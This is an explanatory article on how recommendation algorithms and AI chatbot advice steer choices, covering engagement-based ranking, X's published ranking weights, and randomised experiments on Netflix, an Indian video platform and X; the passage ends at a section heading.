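# How recommendation algorithms and AI advice steer what people watch, whom they meet and what they decide

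## What it means for a recommendation to steer a choice

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, people or actions for a particular user. Video services use these systems to fill their home pages, shops to list products, and dating apps to select profiles. The catalogues are far too long for anyone to read through. On the largest platforms, they had grown to hundreds of millions of items by the 2010s, as Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck note in *Agentic AI* (2026). More recently, chatbots, which compose text in reply to whatever a user types, have taken on the related job of advising people who ask what to do about their health, work and relationships.

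The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 defines a recommender system as any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to users or prioritise it, including by ordering the results of users' own searches. A system therefore counts even if it only ranks items and hides none. A chatbot's private reply fits the definition less clearly, because the law describes online platforms as services that store information for users and disseminate it to the public.

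### A feed, a dating app and a chatbot

A video feed uses recorded behaviour to choose a sequence of videos. When someone opens YouTube or TikTok, one stage of the software retrieves candidates from the whole catalogue and another scores and orders them, because no single ranking model could evaluate every video for every request. According to Gamba and colleagues, the big platforms have converged on much the same signals: how long someone lingers on a post, whether they finish a video, what they share and what they comment on. This recorded behaviour, along with clicks, likes and return visits, is called engagement. The viewer can watch each video, skip it or leave, and those who stay face the same choice again a minute later.

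A dating app uses behaviour too, but it also asks people to describe themselves. Hinge says its inputs include age, gender, location, preferences and "dealbreakers", along with whom a member likes, skips or matches with. Hinge's *how we connect daters* contrasts this with the older practice, in which users set a few filters and did most of the sorting themselves. The process that picks profiles for a member also recommends that member to others.

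Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, describe how a recommendation leads to a match on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service with over 1.5 million cumulative users. The app shows a man a woman's profile (men usually make the first move on CoupLink). He has to log in and send a like, then she has to log in, see it and send one back. The two can write to each other only after both have sent likes, so either can prevent a match by doing nothing. CoupLink predicts the chance of each login and each like, then multiplies the four chances. With invented chances of 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.005, or one match for every 200 recommendations.

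Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their job. The chatbot takes in what the person types, which is one side of the story, and returns a few paragraphs. The person then resigns or stays. Such questions are fairly common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from distinct users. Roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance, and 26% of those, or nearly 10,000 conversations, concerned careers. An automated classifier sorted the conversations, and Claude's users are not representative of the public, so the figures give an order of magnitude for one product.

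These systems differ in how openly they tell people what to do. A ranking puts options in order and leaves the person to read down the list. A suggestion singles out one option, as a "top picks" row does. Advice states what this particular person should do, usually with reasons. Anthropic drew a similar line, counting questions of the form "Should I…?" but not requests for facts or general opinions. The categories overlap, since putting a video at the top of a feed is a way of suggesting it. But a person can dispute the reasons given in advice, and most rankings come without any. Software agents go further when they negotiate a price or select a service on the user's behalf, because the user may no longer make the final decision.

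### Compared with what?

A recommendation steers a choice when the person would have chosen differently with another ranking or with none. Steering is not necessarily bad, since a librarian who hands a reader a better book than the one they came for has also steered them. People can also follow a recommendation without being steered by it. Software puts a video at the top because it predicts that the viewer will like it, so the viewer might well have looked for that video anyway.

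Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) turned this comparison into a quantity in *Performative Power*. For a user *u* and an algorithm *f* that a firm could deploy, *z(u)* is what the user does now and *z_f(u)* is what the user would do under *f*. The firm's "performative power" is the largest average distance between the two, across all users, that any such algorithm could produce. For a video platform, *z* might be the hours a viewer spends on one genre each week. If the available algorithms could change each viewer's hours, up or down, by at most two a week on average, the platform's performative power over that genre is two hours a week.

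Hardt and colleagues use "steering" more narrowly than the definition above, contrasting it with learning. A firm learns when it fits its predictions to the behaviour it already observes, and it steers when it pushes people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or to earn money from. A platform that only learns can still change what somebody watches tonight, and so can steer under the broader definition.

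Nobody can observe what one person would have done under a different ranking, but researchers can compare large groups, and they have found that order alone has a large effect. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this line of research, describes a randomised experiment in which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange search results. It reports that consistently moving a result down could distort as much as 66% of the traffic at the first position.

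The size of the effect also depends on what the recommender is compared with. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to the viewing of about 2 million American Netflix users and simulated replacements for the company's recommender. Random recommendations would lower engagement (here, the chance that a user watches anything on a given day) by 16%, and a list based on popularity would lower it by 12%. Matrix factorisation, the method Netflix used ten years earlier to infer tastes from patterns in who watched what, would lower it by only 4%. All of these alternatives still put some titles ahead of others, which a service with some 7,000 titles could hardly avoid.

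It is even harder to know what someone would have done without the chatbot. They might have asked a friend, searched the web or waited before deciding. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

### A small model of the pull

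Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, use a very simple model of choice to interpret an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. It fits on one line:

V = U + b

U is what an option is really worth to the person. The recommendation bonus, b, is a positive number that counts only if the system recommends that option. The person chooses the option with the highest score, V. Stopping, or watching nothing, is worth 0.

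In an invented example with three videos, suppose U(A) = 0.5, U(B) = 0.3, U(C) = −0.2 and b = 0.4.

| Videos available | Recommended | V of each video | Choice | Real value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | none | 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 | A | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | A | 0.9, 0.3, −0.2 | A | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | B | 0.5, 0.7, −0.2 | B | 0.3 |
| A, B, C | C | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | A | 0.5 |
| C | none | −0.2 | stop | 0 |
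| C | C | 0.2 | C | −0.2 |

Recommending A doesn't change the person's choice, because they already wanted A. Recommending C when A and B are also available doesn't change it either, because the recommendation's bonus is too small to close the gap. Recommending B steers the person from A, worth 0.5, to B, worth 0.3. If C is the only video left, recommending it keeps the person watching when stopping would be better.

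In general, a person picks the recommended option if it trails the best alternative by less than b. Any single choice can therefore leave them worse off by no more than b, here 0.4, though a feed can repeat the choice many times in an evening. A count of plays stays the same when the person switches from A to B and rises by one when C is recommended, even though they are 0.2 worse off in both cases.

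The same arithmetic applies to the decision about a job. If staying is worth 0 to a person and leaving is worth −0.2, a chatbot's endorsement that adds 0.4 to leaving raises it to 0.2, and the person resigns. On a dating app, the bonus may lead one person to send a like, but the other person still has to respond.

Real bonuses are less uniform than this. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate separate bonuses for the title that spans the top of the Netflix page, for the 25 most prominent titles below it and for the top 100, and they let the bonus differ from title to title. Ranking enters the model through prominence, which changes the size of b. For convenience, they assume that a given title in a given position gets the same bonus with every viewer.

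### What the bonus is made of

Taken literally, the model implies that recommendations can never do anyone any good. Someone who would stop without a recommendation has, by assumption, no option worth more than 0, so they would be better off without any extra viewing it produces. Any switch it causes is to something worse. It is hard to believe that recommendations never help when a catalogue has thousands of titles, and the trouble comes from treating b only as pull.

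Aridor and colleagues interpret the bonus as a reduction in search effort. If watching C is worth 0.2 but finding it takes effort worth 0.4, its net value without a recommendation is −0.2, and the person stops. A recommendation removes the effort, so the person watches C and is 0.2 better off. The observable facts are the same as in the last two rows of the table, but the conclusion about whether the recommendation helped is the opposite.

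The bonus may also be information. A person who has never heard of C may assume it is bad when it is in fact worth 0.2. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not show them. They randomly split the 750 films that the site ranked highest for each user into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. Films from the second appeared only in surveys that asked users how good they expected a film to be, which brought it to their attention. The third group was a control. Over six months, the more than 1,000 users watched 1.2% of the control films. Drawing attention to a film raised that share by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised it by 1.8.

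Awareness alone therefore explains rather little of the effect that MovieLens recommendations have on what users watch. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation also moved their expectations towards the site's own prediction, as one would expect if they were learning from it. But MovieLens earns nothing from what people watch, which makes it a favourable place to look for honest information. The balance between awareness and information could be quite different on a feed funded by advertising.

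A less flattering possibility is habit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl, and the host has to work out whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one, and the reflective self decides only when the impulse is absent. People can therefore keep consuming after the point where stopping was better, and in that case C really is worth −0.2. Higher engagement in the model can accompany either higher or lower welfare, depending on the content. A platform that wants to please its users can misjudge which is happening because it sees only what they do.

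A bonus of 0.4 is consistent with all of these explanations, so its size alone is not evidence of manipulation. For this reason, Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much viewers benefit from Netflix's recommendations, even though they can estimate how much viewing the recommendations produce. Distinguishing between the explanations requires evidence beyond the choice itself, such as what people expected beforehand or whether they were glad afterwards.

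### Videos and partners

The model also handles one person at a time. This does little harm with videos, which are non-rival goods, meaning that one person can watch a video without leaving less of it for anyone else. But partners and job vacancies are scarce. If a dating app shows the same woman to a thousand men, most of their likes will come to nothing, however well she suits each of them. Sekiya and colleagues and other economists call this problem congestion. Advice about work can cause it too. Any number of people can read the same chatbot answer, but if it names one employer and a thousand people apply for a job there, only one of them will get it.

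## How feeds are ranked for engagement

Most large feeds put first whatever their software predicts will draw the most engagement from each user, a practice called engagement optimisation. It is easiest to follow on X, formerly Twitter, because X has published parts of its ranking code. In early 2026 it was still the only major social network to have done so, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). When Twitter first released code in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found a standard system of the kind most big platforms use, as he explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*.

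### From a few thousand posts to 35

X published a much fuller version of its code in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, follows a request through it. When someone opens the For You feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. The software finds others with a model that describes the person and each post as lists of numbers, learned from past behaviour, and retrieves posts whose numbers are a good match for the person's.

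A ranking model then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate post. It estimates the chance that this person will like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link or follow its author, and the chance that they will mute, block or report. A few predictions are amounts, such as how many seconds the person will spend looking at it.

The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

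score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at X choose the weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the weights in August 2026 as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. Unwelcome actions have negative weights, such as −234 for a report.

The formula multiplies the weight for each action by the chance that a particular viewer will take that action. Reports are so rare that they need a very large weight to affect the score at all. Because the formula doesn't count likes or reports, some people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

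### Two posts change places

Suppose a viewer follows two accounts. One posts a photograph of a puppy (post A), which she has a 20% chance of liking and a 0.4% chance of replying to. The other posts a complaint about cyclists (post B), which she has a 4% chance of liking and a 1.6% chance of replying to. The probabilities are invented, and the example ignores all other actions. The weight on likes stays at 0.5 throughout.

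| Weight on replies | Score of A (puppy) | Score of B (cyclists) | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10 | A |
| 13.5 | 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154 | 0.02 + 0.216 = 0.236 | B |
| 20 | 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 | 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.34 | B |

The posts swap places when the weight on replies passes about 6.7. The viewer's chances of liking or replying to each post are the same in every row, and only the value the company places on a reply changes.

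In 2023, Twitter published a weight of 13.5 for predicted replies. In August 2026, X used a weight of 5 for most posts and 20 for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other. Because the higher weight applies only to predicted replies, a friend's post that the viewer is unlikely to answer gains almost nothing from it.

X adjusts the weighted sums before it orders the posts. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the account it comes from. If the viewer didn't follow the puppy's owner, A would fall from 0.12 to 0.09 and B would rank first even with the lowest weight on replies. Replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow get the same discount. When several candidate posts come from one author, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25%. X also spreads out similar posts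 and can lift one post from a small account to around fifteenth place.

Even a small predicted chance of a negative reaction can outweigh the rest of a post's score. A one-in-2,000 chance that the viewer will report post B would subtract 0.117 from its score of 0.10, taking it below zero and ranking it behind every post with a positive score.

The 50 best candidates then go through checks for spam and rule-breaking, which are stricter for posts from strangers, and 35 of them reach the screen. The 15 spares replace any posts the checks remove. The software adds advertisements last, and may reorder ordinary posts so that adverts don't appear next to unsuitable ones.

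### What the published code leaves out

Twitter's 2023 code release was, by Narayanan's account, the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter posted the weights separately from the code because it adjusted them so often. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. According to Social Media Today, a reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes an analyst who valued a reply at 27 retweets rather than 13.5. Twitter had already changed the weights file once by the time Narayanan wrote, which may explain the difference.

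X released new code in January 2026 but withheld the weights for "security reasons", and researchers dismissed the result as redacted, according to *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version* (Çelebi, 2026). The August release included the weights. X also said that outsiders could run some of the ranking software themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report.

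The weights have kept changing. In December 2026, an X user called Mick read the code and reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like was weighted at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. Mick also found that X had begun to label posts written to attract replies, apparently so that it can ignore the replies it predicts for them, but one of the switches that would confirm this is missing from the public code.

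Outsiders cannot verify that the published code is what X runs. Narayanan argues that code alone explains little about what people see, because the patterns that decide a ranking come from the data. Two models with different code and the same training data will usually behave more alike than two with the same code and different data. So the weights are good evidence of what a company has decided to reward, but a rather poor guide to which posts benefit.

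### Clicks, watch time and conversation

Companies have changed what they reward. YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on clicks, but around 2011 and 2012 it switched to watch time and session length. Gamba and colleagues describe two explanations that have circulated ever since, including in YouTube's own statements. One is that clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, whereas people tend to finish a video only if it delivers what it promised. The other is that longer sessions have room for more advertisements, and YouTube was trying to make its advertising profitable at the time. Both explanations can be true. Viewers benefit from seeing fewer misleading thumbnails whatever the motive, but the motive affects what a company does when more watch time stops being good for them.

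Facebook announced in January 2018 that its News Feed would start to favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges among friends and family, over passive viewing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The Wall Street Journal, reporting on internal documents in 2021, found that the new formula gave a like one point and a substantial comment 30. Facebook's own researchers had warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments.

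X has moved the other way, towards passive signals. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's formula seemed to ignore whether people paused on a post while scrolling, since people can't help staring at some things they would never choose to share. (It did count two minutes spent inside a conversation that the viewer had clicked on.) The August 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. By simple arithmetic, ten more predicted seconds on the cyclists post would add 0.04, enough to put it ahead of the puppy post with the weight on replies unchanged.

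### Sequence models and generative models

The prediction models changed more than the formula. Older ranking models relied on features that engineers chose, such as how often a viewer had liked a given author. By 2025 and 2026, large platforms were increasingly using models that take in a person's past actions as a sequence, as a language model takes in words, and learn from the data which parts of the sequence matter. X describes its ranker as a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, built on the same design as its Grok language model. It uses a viewer's history to estimate the probability of each action, and the weighted sum then combines these probabilities as before. The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so X can store the scores for three minutes and reuse them when someone refreshes the page.

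Generative recommenders merge some or all of the stages. Engineers give every video a code of a few symbols, so that similar videos have similar codes. The model then writes the code of a video to show next, one symbol at a time, as a chatbot writes a sentence. Google's *PLUM* (2025) adapted a language model to produce candidates for YouTube in this way. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, replaced the whole chain of retrieval and ranking with such a model for about a quarter of its requests. According to its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), this increased time spent by 0.54% in its main app and 1.24% in a lighter version.

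Kuaishou also trained its model with a reward built from predicted likes, viewing and similar actions. The weights in such a system are harder to find because they are no longer in a final formula, but the company still has to choose what to reward. Kuaishou still judged the result by time spent.

### Why engagement is an imperfect proxy

Ranking by engagement serves people well if what they do is a good guide to what they want. Economists call wants inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and wants people report when asked "stated preferences". The two can easily differ. People slow down to look at a car crash, and they reply to a post because it annoyed them. One young person in a study of news feeds liked a single conspiracy post and then got a flood of them.

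Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the errors favour quick emotional reactions over considered judgements. Quick reactions are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that gets better at predicting behaviour will therefore learn mostly about these reactions, which is why better prediction might not fix the problem. Lerman offers this as a framework and has no new data to support it, and a slow signal such as a subscription or a purchase would weaken the effect.

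Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a viewer as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each video takes up time that would be worth 1 unit to her if she spent it on something else. The first N videos are worth 3 units each to her reflective self, so each leaves her 2 units better off. After that she has had enough, and further videos are worth nothing.

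From then on, each new video has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, and she stops at the first one that doesn't. On average she watches p/(1 − p) extra videos, and each lowers the value of the session by 1, so the session is worth 2N − p/(1 − p) to her.

| Feed | Worthwhile videos (N) | Chance of catching the impulsive self (p) | Videos watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
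| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| More compulsive | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| More worthwhile | 18 | 0.5 | 19 | 35 |

A platform that tested either new feed against the original would see viewing rise from 11 videos to 19, even though one feed makes the viewer's evening nearly twice as good and the other takes away almost half its value. The platform could not distinguish the two by predicting the number of videos more accurately, because that requires finding out what the viewer thinks of the videos.

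### Asking Twitter users about their own timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and had them install a browser extension. It collected the first ten posts that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of the posts, in random order. This design holds constant the choice of whom to follow, which had made earlier research hard to interpret because people who follow angry accounts see angry posts under any ranking.

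The team had registered its hypotheses in advance and reported differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers for the chronological posts varied. The posts that the algorithm picked expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological posts and 0.24 more hostility towards the other political side. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27, and slightly happier, by 0.12. After reading the political posts that the algorithm picked, they felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17.

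The researchers asked users whether they wanted to see more posts like these. Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, but they rated its political choices 0.18 lower. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does not cater to stated preferences. That is fair for politics but a little strong as a general conclusion, since users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall. The small size of that preference may be more striking, because Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the site.

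The researchers also built a third timeline for each person, using the ten posts that person most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. Its posts were less angry and less partisan than those the algorithm chose, but almost all of the improvement came from leaving out posts by political opponents and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so a feed based on what people say they want may be calmer but still contain insults aimed at their opponents.

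The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated every post, which people don't do when they scroll normally. The study also captured one moment in early 2023, before X replaced its ranking model. It is good evidence that engagement and stated preference diverged in real users' own Twitter feeds, but the size of the gap on X today is unknown.

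### Young adults as feed designers

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found a wider gap in a much smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, which surveyed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant had a minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much they wanted such posts in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

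In interviews, each participant picked one of three fictional users, named the values that should guide that user's feed, and arranged a feed from 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook, using a similarity measure that gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. Participants tended to rank high-engagement posts lower, and their feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

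The setting made such a result likely. Kim and colleagues had excluded four people who showed no gap between coins and clicks, because they wanted to study how people explain the gap. They deliberately filled the stock with contrasting items, such as fact-checks and conspiracy theories. Their engagement feed was not personalised, though any real one would be. Most importantly, the participants were choosing for somebody else, after a conversation about values. Four of the 20 still produced something like an engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, one of them reasoning that a company's goal is to keep people on the site. The other two wanted trustworthy news but couldn't tell which sources were reliable.

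The feeds young adults curated in this study were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, whereas Milli and colleagues' users preferred not to see posts from their political opponents. This may be because people recommend balance for others more readily than they want it themselves. If so, the curated feeds are better evidence of what young adults think a good feed should contain than of what they would enjoy.

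### How much use is a failure of self-control?

Economists can study whether people endorse their own behaviour without relying on what they say. If people pay or accept a restriction to stop themselves from doing something later, they probably don't endorse doing it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used this idea in *Digital Addiction* (2022), a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received a tool to limit their own future screen time. Although nobody paid them to use it, they cut their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers by about 16%.

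Other participants received money to cut back for a few weeks, and they still used the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. The economists put both results into a model of habit and temptation and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

The 31% figure is larger than the 16% because people can ignore or loosen their own limits, and because the model allows for people who underestimate their problem. It therefore depends more on the model than the 16% does. It also covers everything that makes a phone tempting, including messages from friends and boredom in a queue, so it is not an estimate of what engagement ranking adds. More than two-thirds of use remains, and people would endorse that use, so a company would be wrong to treat all engagement as compulsion.

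### What platforms can say in reply

Defenders of engagement ranking reasonably point out that stated preferences can be aspirational. A person may tell a researcher that they want long articles on public policy, then spend the evening watching comedy clips because they are tired. It isn't obvious that the survey answer reflects what they really want better than the viewing does, especially since they give up an hour to watch for an hour but give up almost nothing to answer a survey. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study doubted that users have firm or consistent preferences about news, and one remarked that people feel liberal on some days and something else on others.

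The platforms also say that they don't rely on engagement alone. In a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning toolkit, Twitter wrote that its surveys and usage figures showed that people were more satisfied with a ranked timeline and more likely to come back. The small overall preference that Milli and colleagues found is consistent with this. The August 2026 code has a place for a survey at the twelfth position in the feed. But surveys and buttons such as "not interested" yield far less data than clicks and viewing times, so, as Milli and colleagues point out, platforms still mainly predict engagement.

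Long-term retention, meaning whether people still use the service weeks or months later, is a better measure than one evening's viewing because someone who regrets their evenings on an app may eventually delete it. In the example of the three feeds, though, a session with the more compulsive feed is still worth 11 to the viewer, compared with 0 if she never opens the app. She therefore has good reason to return the next day, even though the original feed would have given her 19. She would be better off staying away only if the chance of her acting on impulse rose above about 95%, and even then habit might bring her back.

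## How much recommendations change what people choose and think

The best evidence on how much recommendations steer people comes from experiments that give randomly chosen users a different feed. Because the assignment is random, any later difference between the groups is probably due to the feed. In these experiments, feeds regularly change what people watch and how long they stay. Effects on what people think have been much harder to find, although one experiment on X found some.

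### Two months of improvements at Netflix

The Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues, the source of the choice model with the recommendation bonus, ran for 60 days between February and April 2025 and covered 8,559,252 subscribers. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start. The other had the live version, which Netflix's engineers continued to update as they did for most subscribers. In these routine updates, engineers redesigned ranking models, changed how much weight training gave to actions such as plays and thumbs-up, built separate rankers for parts of the interface, and revised the training data.

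Subscribers with the updated recommender watched 0.37% more hours, played 1.2% more distinct titles and watched something on 0.21% more days. For someone who watches ten hours a week, 0.37% is about two extra minutes, which a viewer wouldn't notice. Netflix still has good reason to care, because its members watched nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, and 0.37% of that would be about 360 million hours.

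People also came to rely slightly more on the recommendations. Aridor and colleagues checked whether the first thing each person played in a session came from the recommendations on the home page or from a search, a saved list or a half-watched series. The share from recommendations rose by 0.5%.

Both recommendations and viewing shifted from the most-played 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and changed little for the least-played half. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. The researchers think a recommender recommends hits when it has too little data to tell who would like a lesser-known title. Better models can manage with less data, which helps moderately popular titles most. Hits already reach the people who like them, and the most obscure titles still have too few viewers to learn from.

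It is less clear that viewers ended up with better things to watch. The number of titles they watched for at least half an hour, or to the end if shorter, rose by 1.3%, and the number of thumbs-up they gave rose by 0.57%. But the proportions of plays that lasted that long or earned a thumbs-up both fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues think the extra plays were probably of marginal titles, which people would have skipped without the better recommendations.

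All six authors worked at Netflix during the project, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment. A bigger limitation is that the comparison group still had an excellent recommender, at most two months out of date. The 0.37% therefore measures the effect of a short period of improvement and is weak evidence of what would happen without recommendations. The researchers estimated that the gain in days watched was about 5% of what Netflix would lose by going back to its methods of ten years earlier.

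They also report that recommendations account for about 80% of viewing hours, but that figure includes programmes that people would have looked for anyway.

### A feed of random posts

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, came much closer to removing personalised recommendations. The experiment ran on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users, which Kalra calls TipTop to keep it anonymous. For 2 million randomly chosen users, the platform replaced its ranked feed with posts picked at random. Another 6 million kept the usual feed. Over a month, the random feed cut the time people spent on TipTop by 35% and the number of posts they viewed by 14%, from 247 to 212.

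Kalra focused mainly on political posts that attack India's Muslim minority. People with the random feed saw 27% fewer of them on average, but not everyone saw fewer. Users who had previously seen the most saw about 19 a month instead of 38, while those who had seen the fewest saw 13 instead of 10. The usual algorithm had been concentrating hateful posts on the people who engaged with them and showing fewer to most others.

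Users changed their behavior in response to the new mix. When users with the random feed came across a hateful post, they were 18% more likely to share it. The people with the strongest taste for such posts reduced their use of TipTop the most and reported spending more time on other apps. A later survey of more than 8,000 users found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and it was precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points.

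The algorithm greatly changed what people consumed but had no visible effect on what they believed. Kalra concludes that tastes are largely fixed and that people seek out what suits them. That may be right, but people who moved to other apps could have found the same material there, which would hide some of the algorithm's effect. Removing the algorithm for a month also tells us little about how it affected people when they first joined.

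### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 76% were on the algorithmic feed and 24% on the chronological one. The researchers, who worked without X's cooperation, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks that summer and paid them a few dollars to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

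Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest stayed where they were.

| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of Republican priorities chosen | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
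| Lacked a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved all three opinions in a conservative direction, by about 5 to 7 percentage points. (The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.) Switching it off changed each opinion by about a point at most, and none of the changes was statistically significant. People who switched the algorithm on were also 5 points less likely to cut back on X, but switching it off had no clear effect on use of the site.

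After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on held views similar to those of people who had been using it all along. Long-term users may have changed in the same way years earlier. But the two groups had chosen their own starting feeds, and those who chose the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to be white, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On the Trump investigations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. An index combining all the questions about policy and current news moved by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The evidence that the algorithm had some effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular size. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents,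 while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks. An opinion about a recent prosecution or a foreign leader depends more on what someone has been reading lately.

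### The accounts people keep

The researchers think the effect went only one way because people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduces. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The difference for liberal posts was smaller (33%, compared with 32%). The algorithmic feed also had fewer posts from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%) and more from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%).

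People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. They were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones.

If the algorithm shows a woman posts by an activist she has never heard of and she follows him, she will still see his posts when she returns to the chronological feed. Someone who joined X years ago and never changed the default setting may have followed dozens of such accounts. Turning the algorithm off removes posts from strangers, but not from the activists she already follows. When the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds after the experiment, posts from conservative accounts took up 9 percentage points more of the feed among people who had switched the algorithm on than among those who had never left the chronological feed.

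Other evidence suggests that following someone can change a person's opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 American election campaign. Researchers recommended video creators to young adults and offered some of them $20 for each quiz they passed about the creators' content. Those given this incentive to follow progressive-minded creators moved left on policy. But the researchers chose the creators and paid people for their attention, so accounts that people find in a feed could have a smaller effect.

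Gauthier and colleagues did not randomise whom people followed, so their proposed mechanism for the asymmetry is plausible but unproven. Another possible explanation is that people who had actively chosen the chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the data to match the two starting groups on age, education and similar characteristics. But they could not measure traits such as a desire for control, which they acknowledge may contribute.

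### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

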